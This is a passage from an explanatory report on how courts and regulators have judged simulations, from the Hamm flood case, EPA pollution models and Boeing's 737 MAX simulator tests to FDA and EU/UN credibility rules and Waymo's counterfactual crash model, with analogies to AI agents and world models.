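German law lets an owner act against a first interference with property before it happens, but only if the threat is serious and concrete. The court required the harm to be both likely enough and close enough in time. It set a limit of 30 years because the lake had changed drastically every few decades and nobody could responsibly forecast it for longer. It declined to set a shorter limit because a flood could destroy the house. German flood planning uses 100-year floods, but the judges said that this standard governs public authorities and a claim against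 a private company must meet a stricter one.

The court did not set a minimum probability, but it held that 1 percent was too low, as anything below 5 percent would have been. The law requires less probability when the possible harm is more serious, so the predicted depth also mattered. A flood that caused structural damage would be even less likely than the 1 percent event. Lliuya's own experts had proposed a threshold of about 10 percent, the chance that a 300-year event occurs within 30 years.

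The court had asked the experts about a "sufficient probability," which their first report took to mean more than 50 percent. They therefore tested a flood of the size expected once every 45 years and reported that it would miss the house. Their result gave little information about the risk of a rarer, larger flood, and in April 2024 the judges asked for the probability itself. An expert who is not told the legal threshold may build a guess about it into the simulation.

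Lliuya also cited a 1988 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a lemonade bottle that exploded and injured a person's eye. The risk in that case was below 0.1 percent. The Hamm judges distinguished the case because a manufacturer keeps producing bottles, so even a tiny risk leads to repeated accidents. By that reasoning, a widely used AI agent is more like the bottles than the lake. If it causes harm in one task out of 100,000 and performs a million tasks a day, it will cause harm about ten times a day.

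### What the court said about emitters

The court's finding on the flood concerns this house and this lake, and is separate from its view that a large emitter can in principle be liable. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains that the court considered the claim "valid on its face," meaning that it could succeed if the alleged facts were true. The judges accepted that German property law could apply to a company whose emissions contribute to a danger on another continent. They also rejected RWE's arguments that Lliuya had sued too late and was himself responsible because he had acquired a house in a danger zone.

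RWE (2025) said that an attempt to create a legal precedent had failed, while Germanwatch, which supported Lliuya, said in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that the court had made legal history. The judges had a reason to address liability, because spending years on evidence would have been pointless if the claim had to fail anyway. But the dismissal would stand even if their reasoning on liability were wrong. They refused leave to appeal, and the sum at stake was too small for Lliuya to challenge that refusal, according to Linklaters' *Peruvian farmer's defeat against RWE*. Germany's highest civil court has therefore not reviewed the liability reasoning. Future claimants can cite that reasoning, but they will need their own evidence of danger.

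### Court-appointed experts or party experts?

When one side hires the modeler, the other side may have to fight for access to the model, as Singer did over its brake device and Pickett did over DNA software. In Hamm, neither side owned the simulation or had a trade secret in it. Both sides received the same reports, and their experts questioned Katzenbach and Hübl at the hearing. One of the avalanche programs, AvaFrame, is open source, and the US Army Corps of Engineers distributes HEC-RAS, which the experts used to simulate clear water, for free. With enough money, Lliuya's side could have rebuilt much of the chain of simulations, although his experts' calculations stopped at the rockfall.

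Questioning at the hearing corrected at least one mistake by the court's experts. They had written that BGC forgot to multiply its rockfall frequency by the area of the slopes. A BGC engineer explained that the firm had multiplied by the area but left that step out of its report, and the judges accepted the explanation.

However, court-appointed experts are harder to challenge. The Hamm judges spent about two pages on the credentials of the two professors, Katzenbach and Hübl, and sided with them on every major dispute. In an American court, a party expert who extrapolated from five events to a 3,000-year flood would have faced a challenge under Rule 702 before testifying. Katzenbach and Hübl also reported jointly, which can hide disagreement. In *Gissantaner*, the Michigan judge appointed two experts who reached different conclusions about the DNA sample, so she learned that the question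 was contested.

The German arrangement is also slow and expensive. The appeal took more than eight years, and CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the court and expert costs at around €800,000. The judges ordered Lliuya to pay the costs of the appeal.

Appointing a neutral expert would solve only part of the access problem for a world model. Katzenbach and Hübl could build their own model of the lake from a drone survey and existing software, but an outsider cannot rebuild a developer's learned simulator without its weights and training data. The expert would still need the developer's cooperation or a court order. But a developer would have less reason to resist inspection by an expert who worked for the judge instead of its opponent.

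## Ohio v. EPA and the Boeing 737 MAX: simulations that regulators accepted

The judges in Hamm commissioned a simulation to decide a lawsuit. Regulators usually accept simulations long before anyone sues, and judges reviewing those decisions ask only whether they were arbitrary. In 1986 a federal appeals court found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had failed even that lenient test by setting pollution limits for two Ohio power plants with a model that nobody had checked at those sites. About thirty years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX, which was based partly on simulator tests that left out alarms a real failure would set off. Two of the airliners then crashed, killing 346 people.

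### From smokestack to emission limit

Power plants release sulfur dioxide, a harmful gas, when they burn coal or oil. Under the national standard at the time, the 24-hour average concentration could exceed 0.14 parts per million only once a year. Sulfur dioxide levels in parts of the Cleveland area exceeded the national limits, so EPA had to restrict emissions from the Eastlake and Avon Lake plants, both on the shore of Lake Erie.

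It relied on a program called CRSTER. As the Sixth Circuit's *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986) explains, the program used a year of weather data and details of the plant, such as the height of its smokestacks and the sulfur content of its fuel, to calculate how the smoke would spread. It gave the results as readings at 180 imaginary monitors, arranged in five rings around the plant. For a monitor on the ground directly downwind, the usual equation for a model of this type is

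C = Q / (πuwd) × e^(−H²/2d²)

where C is the concentration of the gas, Q is the rate at which the stack emits it, u is the wind speed, H is the height of the plume's center, and w and d measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically.

Because C is proportional to Q, an agency can set the limit by scaling the modeled emissions until the predicted concentrations just meet the standard. Any error in the model therefore causes an error in the limit. If the model predicts half the true concentration, the limit will let the plant emit about twice as much as it should.

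In 1976, EPA had used a different program, Urban RAM, to set the first limits at 1.43 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTUs (a unit of heat) for Eastlake and 1.15 for Avon Lake. The plants' owner showed that Urban RAM's predictions were too high compared with actual measurements. EPA eventually switched to CRSTER, and in 1980 it raised the limits roughly fourfold, to 5.65 pounds at Eastlake and 4.1 or 4.65 at Avon Lake, depending on the fuel. Four northeastern states and a local lung association wanted stricter limits and challenged EPA's use of CRSTER.

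### Why tests at other plants were not enough

EPA had validated CRSTER at four other power plants, three in southern Ohio and one on Cape Cod Bay in Massachusetts. The user's manual described the program as generally accurate within a factor of two, meaning that its predictions should fall between half and double the measured value. CRSTER's predictions of the year's second-highest one-hour reading were that accurate at only two-thirds of the sampling sites.

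CRSTER also consistently underpredicted the second-highest 24-hour reading. This was the most damaging result because the standard allowed one day a year above the limit, so the second-worst day determined whether a place complied. If CRSTER predicted 0.14 parts per million for that day and the true figure was 50 percent higher, people nearby would be breathing 0.21.

Nobody had tested the program at Eastlake or Avon Lake. All sides appeared to agree that Lake Erie significantly affected how the smoke spread, but the court had no information about what the effect was. On a sunny day, for instance, smoke can drift inland in a layer of cool lake air until it meets the turbulent air above warm ground, which carries it down to the surface. A model that assumes the same conditions along the plume's whole path tends to miss this.

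Judge Merritt concluded that EPA acted arbitrarily by relying on CRSTER without checking it at the two plants. He pointed out that EPA's own guidelines encouraged using measurements to validate models. EPA had also abandoned Urban RAM because of a comparison with local measurements, but it never made that comparison for CRSTER. The comparison would have required about a year of data. The plants were already running and emitting more than the new limits allowed, so there was pollution to measure.

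The ruling did not require every model to be tested at every site. Merritt acknowledged that another appeals court had upheld models without such tests, and Judge Engel declined to join this part of the decision until he had heard more from the parties. In a second opinion that August, the Sixth Circuit reaffirmed its conclusion but denied insisting "that all models be validated at all sites." It faulted EPA because earlier tests had shown that accuracy varied from plant to plant, and these plants had a known local feature that nobody had studied. By the same reasoning, if a simulator predicted a warehouse robot's failures well in some buildings and badly in others, a developer could not assume that it would work in a new building with an unfamiliar layout.

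Rejecting the model did not make the air cleaner, because EPA had suspended both the 1976 and 1980 limits and the court sent the matter back to the agency to start again.

### A forecast for 1995

Five years earlier, another appeals court had accepted a model that was at least as uncertain. In 1979 EPA issued a rule for new coal-fired power plants. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted every new plant to remove at least 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. EPA preferred a variable standard that let plants burning low-sulfur coal remove as little as 70 percent. It used an economic model to forecast the effects each option would have in 1995.

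The model predicted that national emissions would be about 20.6 million tons under either standard, and that the variable standard would cost half a billion dollars a year less. A stricter rule did not reduce emissions in the model because it made new plants more expensive, so utilities ran their older, dirtier plants longer. This result followed from the fairly ordinary assumption that utilities minimize their costs, though the Sierra Club called it a "perverse hypothesis."

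In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit was sympathetic to the complaint about the reliability of EPA's model. It described such models as "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation" and noted that slight changes to key assumptions could drastically change the results. The court still upheld EPA's use of the model because the agency had published its assumptions, answered the main objections, admitted the uncertainties, and taken responsibility for the final decision instead of leaving it to the computer.

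EPA had also rerun the model with assumptions that the Sierra Club considered more realistic. Higher oil prices made no significant difference. When EPA also assumed slower growth in nuclear power, the stricter rule produced lower emissions, but only by 100,000 tons, at an extra cost of $1.8 billion. So the model could not reliably show which rule would produce less pollution. The court upheld EPA's choice because the stricter rule's advantage was small and expensive. In *AT&T*, by contrast, the government had to prove that prices would probably rise, and modest changes to the inputs reversed that conclusion.

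The two decisions are compatible, though neither appeals court explained how. A court has less reason to be lenient with an agency that skips a feasible test than with one that has no test to run. Nobody in 1979 could compare a forecast for 1995 with what happened, so publishing the assumptions and varying them were about the best checks available. EPA, however, could have checked CRSTER against a year of measurements.

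### A solid that the model treated as a gas

EPA lost again when it applied a model to a substance that the model did not describe. Congress had told the agency to decide which of 189 hazardous air pollutants posed a high risk even in small quantities. A high-risk designation restricted how manufacturers could use a program that postponed stricter controls.

EPA used the same calculation for most pollutants. It assumed that ten tons a year of a generic gas left a 10-meter stack at 20°C in average weather, and predicted a concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter some distance away. EPA listed a pollutant if this prediction was at least ten times the safe level, meaning the concentration a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. For MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, the safe level was 0.05 micrograms per cubic meter, so the prediction was about 100 times the safe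 level.

But MDI is a solid at 20°C, tends not to evaporate, and usually spreads as fine particles. When the manufacturers' trade association told EPA this, EPA replied that MDI was probably released at higher temperatures and would then behave like a gas. The record showed that it was still solid at 37°C. EPA had originally planned to list a pollutant only if at least one facility reported emitting more than ten tons of it a year, a test it called a "reality check." It dropped the test because small facilities did not report their emissions. The association's data showed that no facility emitted that much MDI, but EPA then dismissed the data as irrelevant.

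In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down the listing, finding no rational relationship "between the model and the molecule." It also faulted EPA for relying on a minor health effect. Judge Ginsburg was otherwise generous to modelers, writing that a model is meant to simplify, that its usefulness normally matters more than the accuracy of its assumptions, and that EPA did not have to justify it separately for each chemical. The association objected to the model's single imaginary stack because MDI leaked from many points around a factory, but he accepted the simplification because the association had not shown that MDI was unusual in this respect.

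He limited this deference by saying that judges should examine a model's fit more closely when an agency applies it inflexibly and someone presents specific evidence that it does not suit their case. The people the model affects therefore have to find the mismatch. That is reasonable for a trade association that knows its own chemical, but affected people can do this only if they can see the model's assumptions.

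### What Boeing tried in the simulator

EPA had to answer public comments on its models. The FAA reviews safety assessments that aircraft manufacturers write themselves, and it doesn't invite public comment, so fewer people can notice an omission.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed a steep angle, so one faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

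The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed this danger. Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator in which the stabilizer moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The simulator reproduced the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the dropping nose, but not the faulty sensor or the other warnings it would cause. Boeing told investigators that it had wanted to see how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, regardless of what caused it.

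Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem, would need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, would follow the emergency procedure they had memorized, and would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. The NTSB report does not define "immediate" in seconds. FAA guidance contained the same assumption, and Boeing used it for all its airplane models.

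On this basis Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." Such a hazard should rarely occur and might make the plane harder to control or add to the crew's workload. The rating determined how strict the requirements were for equipment, procedures and training. In March 2016 Boeing expanded what MCAS could do at low speeds. Pilots tried the failure in a simulator again, and the rating stayed the same.

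### The same failure in flight

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The table uses the NTSB's account to compare Boeing's test with the two flights.

| | Simulator test | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the movement | A command from Boeing's engineers | A left sensor reading about 20° above the right one | A left sensor reading about 59° above the right one |
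| Stall warning (a shaking control column) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilots' response | Boeing assumed immediate, correct action | Crew countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few fully | Captain only partly countered the first movement; crew later cut power to the stabilizer, then apparently restored it |

The alarms missing from the simulator could mislead pilots as well as distract them. A shaking control column warns that the plane is about to stall, and the usual remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. The pilots were therefore warned of one problem while MCAS was creating nearly the opposite one. Pilots in the simulator had only the moving stabilizer to diagnose.

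Boeing had some basis for believing that pilots could recover. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same failure in the same aircraft and landed safely. But that crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. They countered several movements of the stabilizer before the captain cut power to it, he switched the power back on once before leaving it off, and they worked through three checklists.

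The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The agency was working from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in a press release that it had not analyzed the crews' actions. The agency also did not establish that a fuller test would have produced a worse rating, though that seems likely because the crews on all three flights were slower to identify the problem than Boeing had assumed.

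Regulators had some warning of this weakness. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design, and that the ways of checking assumptions about pilots needed improvement. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods and to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

A more realistic simulator would not have helped if Boeing had still left the faulty sensor out of the scenario. Developers who rely on human supervisors to stop an AI agent's mistakes could make the same error. If a simulated supervisor sees each mistake alone on a screen, the test will probably overstate how well a real supervisor catches mistakes among dozens of other notifications.

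### Disclosure after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to an FAA notice that quotes the law, it orders the FAA to make manufacturers of large airliners submit safety-critical information, including how systems work, what they are meant to do and how they can fail. This applies even when the FAA has delegated certification work. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed a rule to implement the requirement and to make manufacturers keep disclosing such information after they receive a certificate.

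The U.S. Code also bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer shows that it has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. Another passage requires those assumptions to rest on "test data, analysis, or other technical validation methods" and to reflect the scientific consensus among specialists in human performance. The ban begins only after the FAA has issued regulations on the subject.

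These provisions address much of what went wrong. FAA staff who have a list of a system's failure modes can compare it with the failures the manufacturer simulated. But the word "analysis" may let a manufacturer justify its assumptions without putting pilots through the full set of alarms. Response time is also only part of the problem: the Ethiopian captain began to counter the first movement about three seconds after it ended, but he did not counter it fully. And manufacturers disclose the information to the FAA, not to the public, so the law does not provide the outside criticism that reassured the judges in *Costle*.

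### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in an agreement that postponed prosecution, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The opinion also attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with those changes, but only as background, since the appeal was about the rights of the victims' families. That explanation is consistent with the NTSB's, because pilots who do not know about a system will find it harder to identify among several alarms.

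The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records what followed. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention program. Boeing agreed to a plea deal, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it that December. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing put about $1.1 billion toward a criminal penalty, compensation for the victims' families, and compliance and safety programs. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability," as FlightGlobal reported. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May.

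The charge against Boeing never went to trial, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the simulator tests were adequate. Boeing's admission concerns what the two employees told the FAA.

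## Medical devices and automated vehicles: rules for accepting a simulation

In the pollution and 737 MAX cases, judges and investigators found fault with simulations after a regulator had relied on them. Regulators of medical devices and automated vehicles have instead published in advance what a manufacturer must show. Under their rules, a manufacturer needs better evidence for a simulation when a wrong answer could do more harm. In American evidence law, by contrast, a judge applies the same more-likely-than-not standard under Rule 702 regardless of how serious the harm is.

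### Medical devices: starting with the decision

Companies that want to sell a heart valve or an artificial joint in the United States sometimes send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simulations as part of their evidence. In a 2021 draft, the agency complained that these submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting the model, as Lenz (2022) noted in a law blog post. The final version, FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), came out that November. It draws on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) whose initials stand for verification and validation. The standard has the company work through these steps:

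1. State the question of interest, which is the decision somebody has to make about the device.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will calculate, and what other evidence will inform the decision.
3. Rate the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could cause.
4. Set goals for the model's credibility in proportion to that risk, gather the evidence, and judge whether it is good enough.

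Suppose a company makes a hip implant with a metal stem in ten sizes and wants to know whether every size will withstand years of walking. Its simulation program calculates a peak stress of 400 megapascals (MPa) in the weakest stem and 310 in the next weakest. In validation tests, the program's errors never exceeded 10 percent.

The company might use the program only to choose which stem to put in a machine that bends it millions of times. The true stress should be at least 360 MPa in the first stem and at most 341 MPa in the second, so the company has picked the right one. The program's influence is modest, because the company will use the bending test to judge whether the stem is strong enough.

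Alternatively, the company might skip the machine and rely on the program alone. If the metal can withstand 430 MPa indefinitely, the calculated stress of 400 MPa looks safe, but the true stress could be as high as 440 MPa. A broken stem means another operation either way, but the program now has more influence on the decision, so the accuracy that was ample for choosing a stem is no longer enough.

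V&V 40 also covers whether the validation tests measured the quantity that matters, under conditions like those in the context of use. The crash simulation in *Sipin* would have failed on this point because nobody had validated the program for people inside a car.

The weak point is the risk rating, which the company proposes. Boeing's rating of an MCAS failure, for example, rested partly on unrealistic simulator tests. V&V 40 partly protects against this because a company bases the rating on how it plans to use the model, not on the model's results. FDA reviewers can also disagree with the rating.

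The guidance covers models built on physics or known biological mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A company could still submit results from a world model, but it could not cite this guidance as the standard the results met.

### AI models in drug decisions

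In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that adapts the same steps to AI models whose results support decisions about drugs. The company again defines the question and the context of use and rates the risk. It then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. The main change is that the evidence concerns the data used to train and test the model instead of the equations behind it.

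In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model predicts which patients are at low risk and can go home instead of staying in the hospital for monitoring. The model risk is high if the prediction is the only basis for that decision, because the model then has a great deal of influence and a mistake could kill someone. When the evidence for the model falls short, the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, or it can narrow the model's use. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind companies.

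This approach suits world models better than the device guidance does, but it still isn't a close match. A model that sorts patients gives one answer per patient, which the company can compare with what happened to that patient. A world model instead generates a long chain of events in which each step depends on the one before, so a small early error can make all the later steps wrong.

### What a carmaker must document in Europe

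The European Union has binding rules for automated vehicles. A manufacturer needs approval for a type of vehicle before selling it, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is no riskier overall than a manually driven one in comparable service. It may use simulation as part of the evidence if it establishes the credibility of its "virtual toolchain," the programs that together simulate the road, the sensors and the vehicle.

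| Subject | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The reasons for its modeling assumptions, how they limit the tool, and how realistic the tool needs to be |
| Validation | The scenarios it compared with reality, the measures it compared (such as when the car brakes), and why the remaining mismatch is acceptable for the purpose |
| Uncertainty | Errors from the input data, the fitted parameters, the model's structure and the arithmetic, and their combined effect on the results |
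| Version control | What changed in each release, which version produced the data used for approval (the manufacturer must keep a copy), and the setup behind each result |
| Staff competence | The training and experience of the people who validate the tool and of those who run the tests |

All of this goes into a "simulation handbook," which the manufacturer must maintain for as long as it uses the tool. The European Commission also scales the work to the risk, using nearly the same factors as V&V 40: the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about those in between.

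Under the uncertainty requirement, the manufacturer must add safety margins that reflect how uncertain the simulation is. Say a carmaker runs 20 emergency stops on a track and repeats them in simulation. The real car stops an average of 0.3 meters closer to the pedestrian dummy than the simulated car does, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. If the simulated car then stops one meter short of a pedestrian, the best estimate is that the real car would stop 0.7 meters short. Assuming the differences follow a bell curve, the real car would hit the pedestrian about 8 percent of the time. To reduce that to about 1 in 740, the carmaker would have to require the simulated car to stop at least 1.8 meters short. But 20 stops are far too few to show that the differences follow a bell curve out to such rare cases.

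The regulation sets no numerical threshold for how closely a simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses one and justifies it. This is probably unavoidable in a rule that covers everything from tire models to simulated cameras, but it means two national authorities could reach different conclusions from the same handbook.

The oddly worded rule on staff says the authority may not "substitute its judgment" about the staff's expertise "with that of the manufacturer." Read literally, this stops the authority from simply adopting the manufacturer's opinion, but lawyers usually use such phrases to mean that the authority may not overrule the manufacturer. The preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's quality management, which favors the second reading.

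### What the authority can check on a track

Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness physical tests that suit the vehicle's intended use, and it chooses the speeds, targets and other settings. For example, the car must keep its lane for at least five minutes and avoid a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h. Simulated runs cannot replace these tests. The authority may also run physical tests on the complete simulation tool, which would let it check the manufacturer's accuracy claims for itself.

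The credibility rules make it possible to rerun the simulations, though they do not explicitly grant a right to do so, because the manufacturer must store the versions it used and be able to repeat exactly any simulation that involves chance. This is more than Singer got from the experts who testified about its brake device or Pickett was offered for TrueAllele. However, the right to inspect belongs to the authority, not to an injured person who sues later.

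The track tests protect the public less than they might appear to, because they cover fairly ordinary situations. The regulation recommends simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a real road, so a manufacturer will rely on its simulator most where it has the fewest physical results to compare it with. Nobody can safely stage hundreds of high-speed crashes with real pedestrians to get those results, whereas EPA could have taken measurements at the two Ohio power plants.

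Reporting after approval partly fills this gap. Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of crashes that cause injuries or serious damage, and must show every year that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale. If the simulator was too optimistic, the road data should eventually show it, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

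The EU has limited sales of each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, so relatively few people are affected for now. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) laid the groundwork for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. It left the rules on simulation credibility unchanged.

### The United Nations regulation

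The United Nations has now written rules for a much larger market. Its vehicle standards forum, WP.29, voted for them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that each decide how much of it to put into national law.

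Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gave member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The final text combines the proposal submitted to the forum with a list of June amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarizes. Most were editorial, but some changed the requirements for data recording and for what a vehicle does when it cannot continue driving normally. Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. That argument will usually include simulation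 results.

The requirements for simulation resemble the EU's. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* summarizes the draft of the global technical regulation, which required manufacturers to describe each tool's scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft didn't require a specific level of realism, but it did require quality proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, so his claim that simulation is now mandatory deserves some caution. His list of requirements is more dependable, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June proposal with the same requirement to document each tool's scope and limitations.

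Assessors will be able to run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's safety case. Under proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), those tests may be virtual if they stay within the simulation tool's capabilities. They may also cover conditions at or beyond the limits of what the vehicle was designed for. The forum's working group hopes the full guidance document will be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

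Britain and the European Commission want to let manufacturers replace some physical tests in other UN vehicle regulations with virtual ones, using Regulation 185 as the model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the idea left several issues open, including how to define levels of credibility and how large the safety margins should be. Both are central to the scheme, and regulators have not agreed on them even for conventional simulators.

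The United States has so far issued only voluntary guidance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began updating its guidance in July 2026 and is taking comments until July 2027. One possible chapter would cover advanced methods of verification and validation.

### Could a generative world model pass?

A carmaker could train a generative world model on driving video and test its driving software in traffic that the model generates frame by frame. The EU's definitions don't rule this out. They describe simulation broadly, as "the imitation of the operation of a real-world process or system over time," and the Commission wanted rules general enough for many types of model. So the carmaker would have to meet the same requirements as anyone else.

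Version control would be the easiest. The carmaker can store the model's weights, code, settings and the random numbers used in each run. Repeating a run exactly takes more care, because chips that do many calculations at once may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can grow as each frame feeds into the next. Developers can usually force a fixed order, though this slows the simulation somewhat. A carmaker that rents a world model from another company would also need a frozen copy, because the supplier might update the model after the approval tests.

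Verification is a worse fit, because no specification describes how the network's cyclists should move. The European Commission also requires the manufacturer to search the inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unrealistic behavior. A conventional braking scenario with six settings of ten values each has a million combinations, which a computer can run through. A high-definition video frame consists of about 6.2 million numbers, so a computer can't try every combination. The carmaker could vary the weather, the speeds and the number of pedestrians instead of individual pixels, but this would miss a fault triggered by something nobody thought to vary.

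The regulation suggests addressing uncertainty in a model's structure by comparing different modeling approaches where possible. The carmaker could train several world models, or compare one with a physics-based simulator. Agreement would be reassuring, but models trained on the same recordings may make the same errors, just as independent DNA programs may share a mistaken assumption.

A carmaker can validate the model for situations it can stage or has recorded, by measuring when the car brakes and how close it comes to a collision, then comparing the results with those inside the model. It is harder to meet the requirement to choose enough validation scenarios that the tool "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope." No simulator can guarantee that, but a physics-based one gives engineers a reason to extrapolate, because the same equations govern braking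 at 50 km/h and at 60. A world model has no such equations, and ordinary driving video contains few crashes, which are the events that are most important to simulate accurately in a safety test.

A world model could therefore probably qualify for a narrow purpose, such as testing how a car responds when others cut in front of it on a highway, if its results closely matched track tests. It would be much harder to accept as the main evidence about rare and dangerous events. Phrases such as "if applicable" and "whenever possible" leave room for a more lenient decision, so a lot would depend on the authority.

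Regulators have begun to discuss a related problem with "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on these systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper raises concerns about how little anyone can see of the system's decision-making, whether its behavior is reproducible, and how investigators would find the cause of an accident. Japan was writing about the AI that drives the car, but each concern applies equally to an AI that simulates the road. If a carmaker uses both and a simulated car hits a simulated pedestrian, its engineers may struggle to tell whether the driving software made a mistake or the world model made the pedestrian move in an impossible way. The working group that will consider Japan's paper has until January 2029 to propose changes to the regulations.

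## Waymo: simulated crashes and simulated human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses learned simulators to train and test its driving software. It also simulates human drivers to compare with the software. After one of its cars hit a child in January 2026, Waymo said that an attentive human would have hit her at more than twice the speed. It announced this result without the calculation, but simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most.

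### The crash in Santa Monica

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a crash on the morning of January 23. A Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away empty. Five cars were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was going 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, and she reported minor injuries.

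Five days after the crash, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model," a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its software.

The car's sensors could measure the first speed, and investigators can check it against video, although the NTSB's preliminary report confirms only the 17 mph. The second speed comes from a counterfactual simulation in which a simulated human driver replaces the software and everything else, including the car's approach speed, stays the same.

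### The attentive driver

The model was probably NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict." Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes a driver who is always attentive and "simply does not exist in the human population." Such a driver is harder to match than an average one, which counts in Waymo's favor.

The main difficulty is deciding how quickly such a driver reacts. A laboratory can time people from the moment a light comes on, but real traffic often has no clear moment to "start the clock," as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. Waymo's researchers start it when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. They then fit a straight line to data on real drivers, who take longer to react when the surprise unfolds more slowly. A child coming out from behind an SUV is a sudden surprise, so the model should predict a fast reaction. Waymo can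 also move the whole line up or down to represent slower or faster drivers, so the company has to choose from a range of drivers covered by "attentive human."

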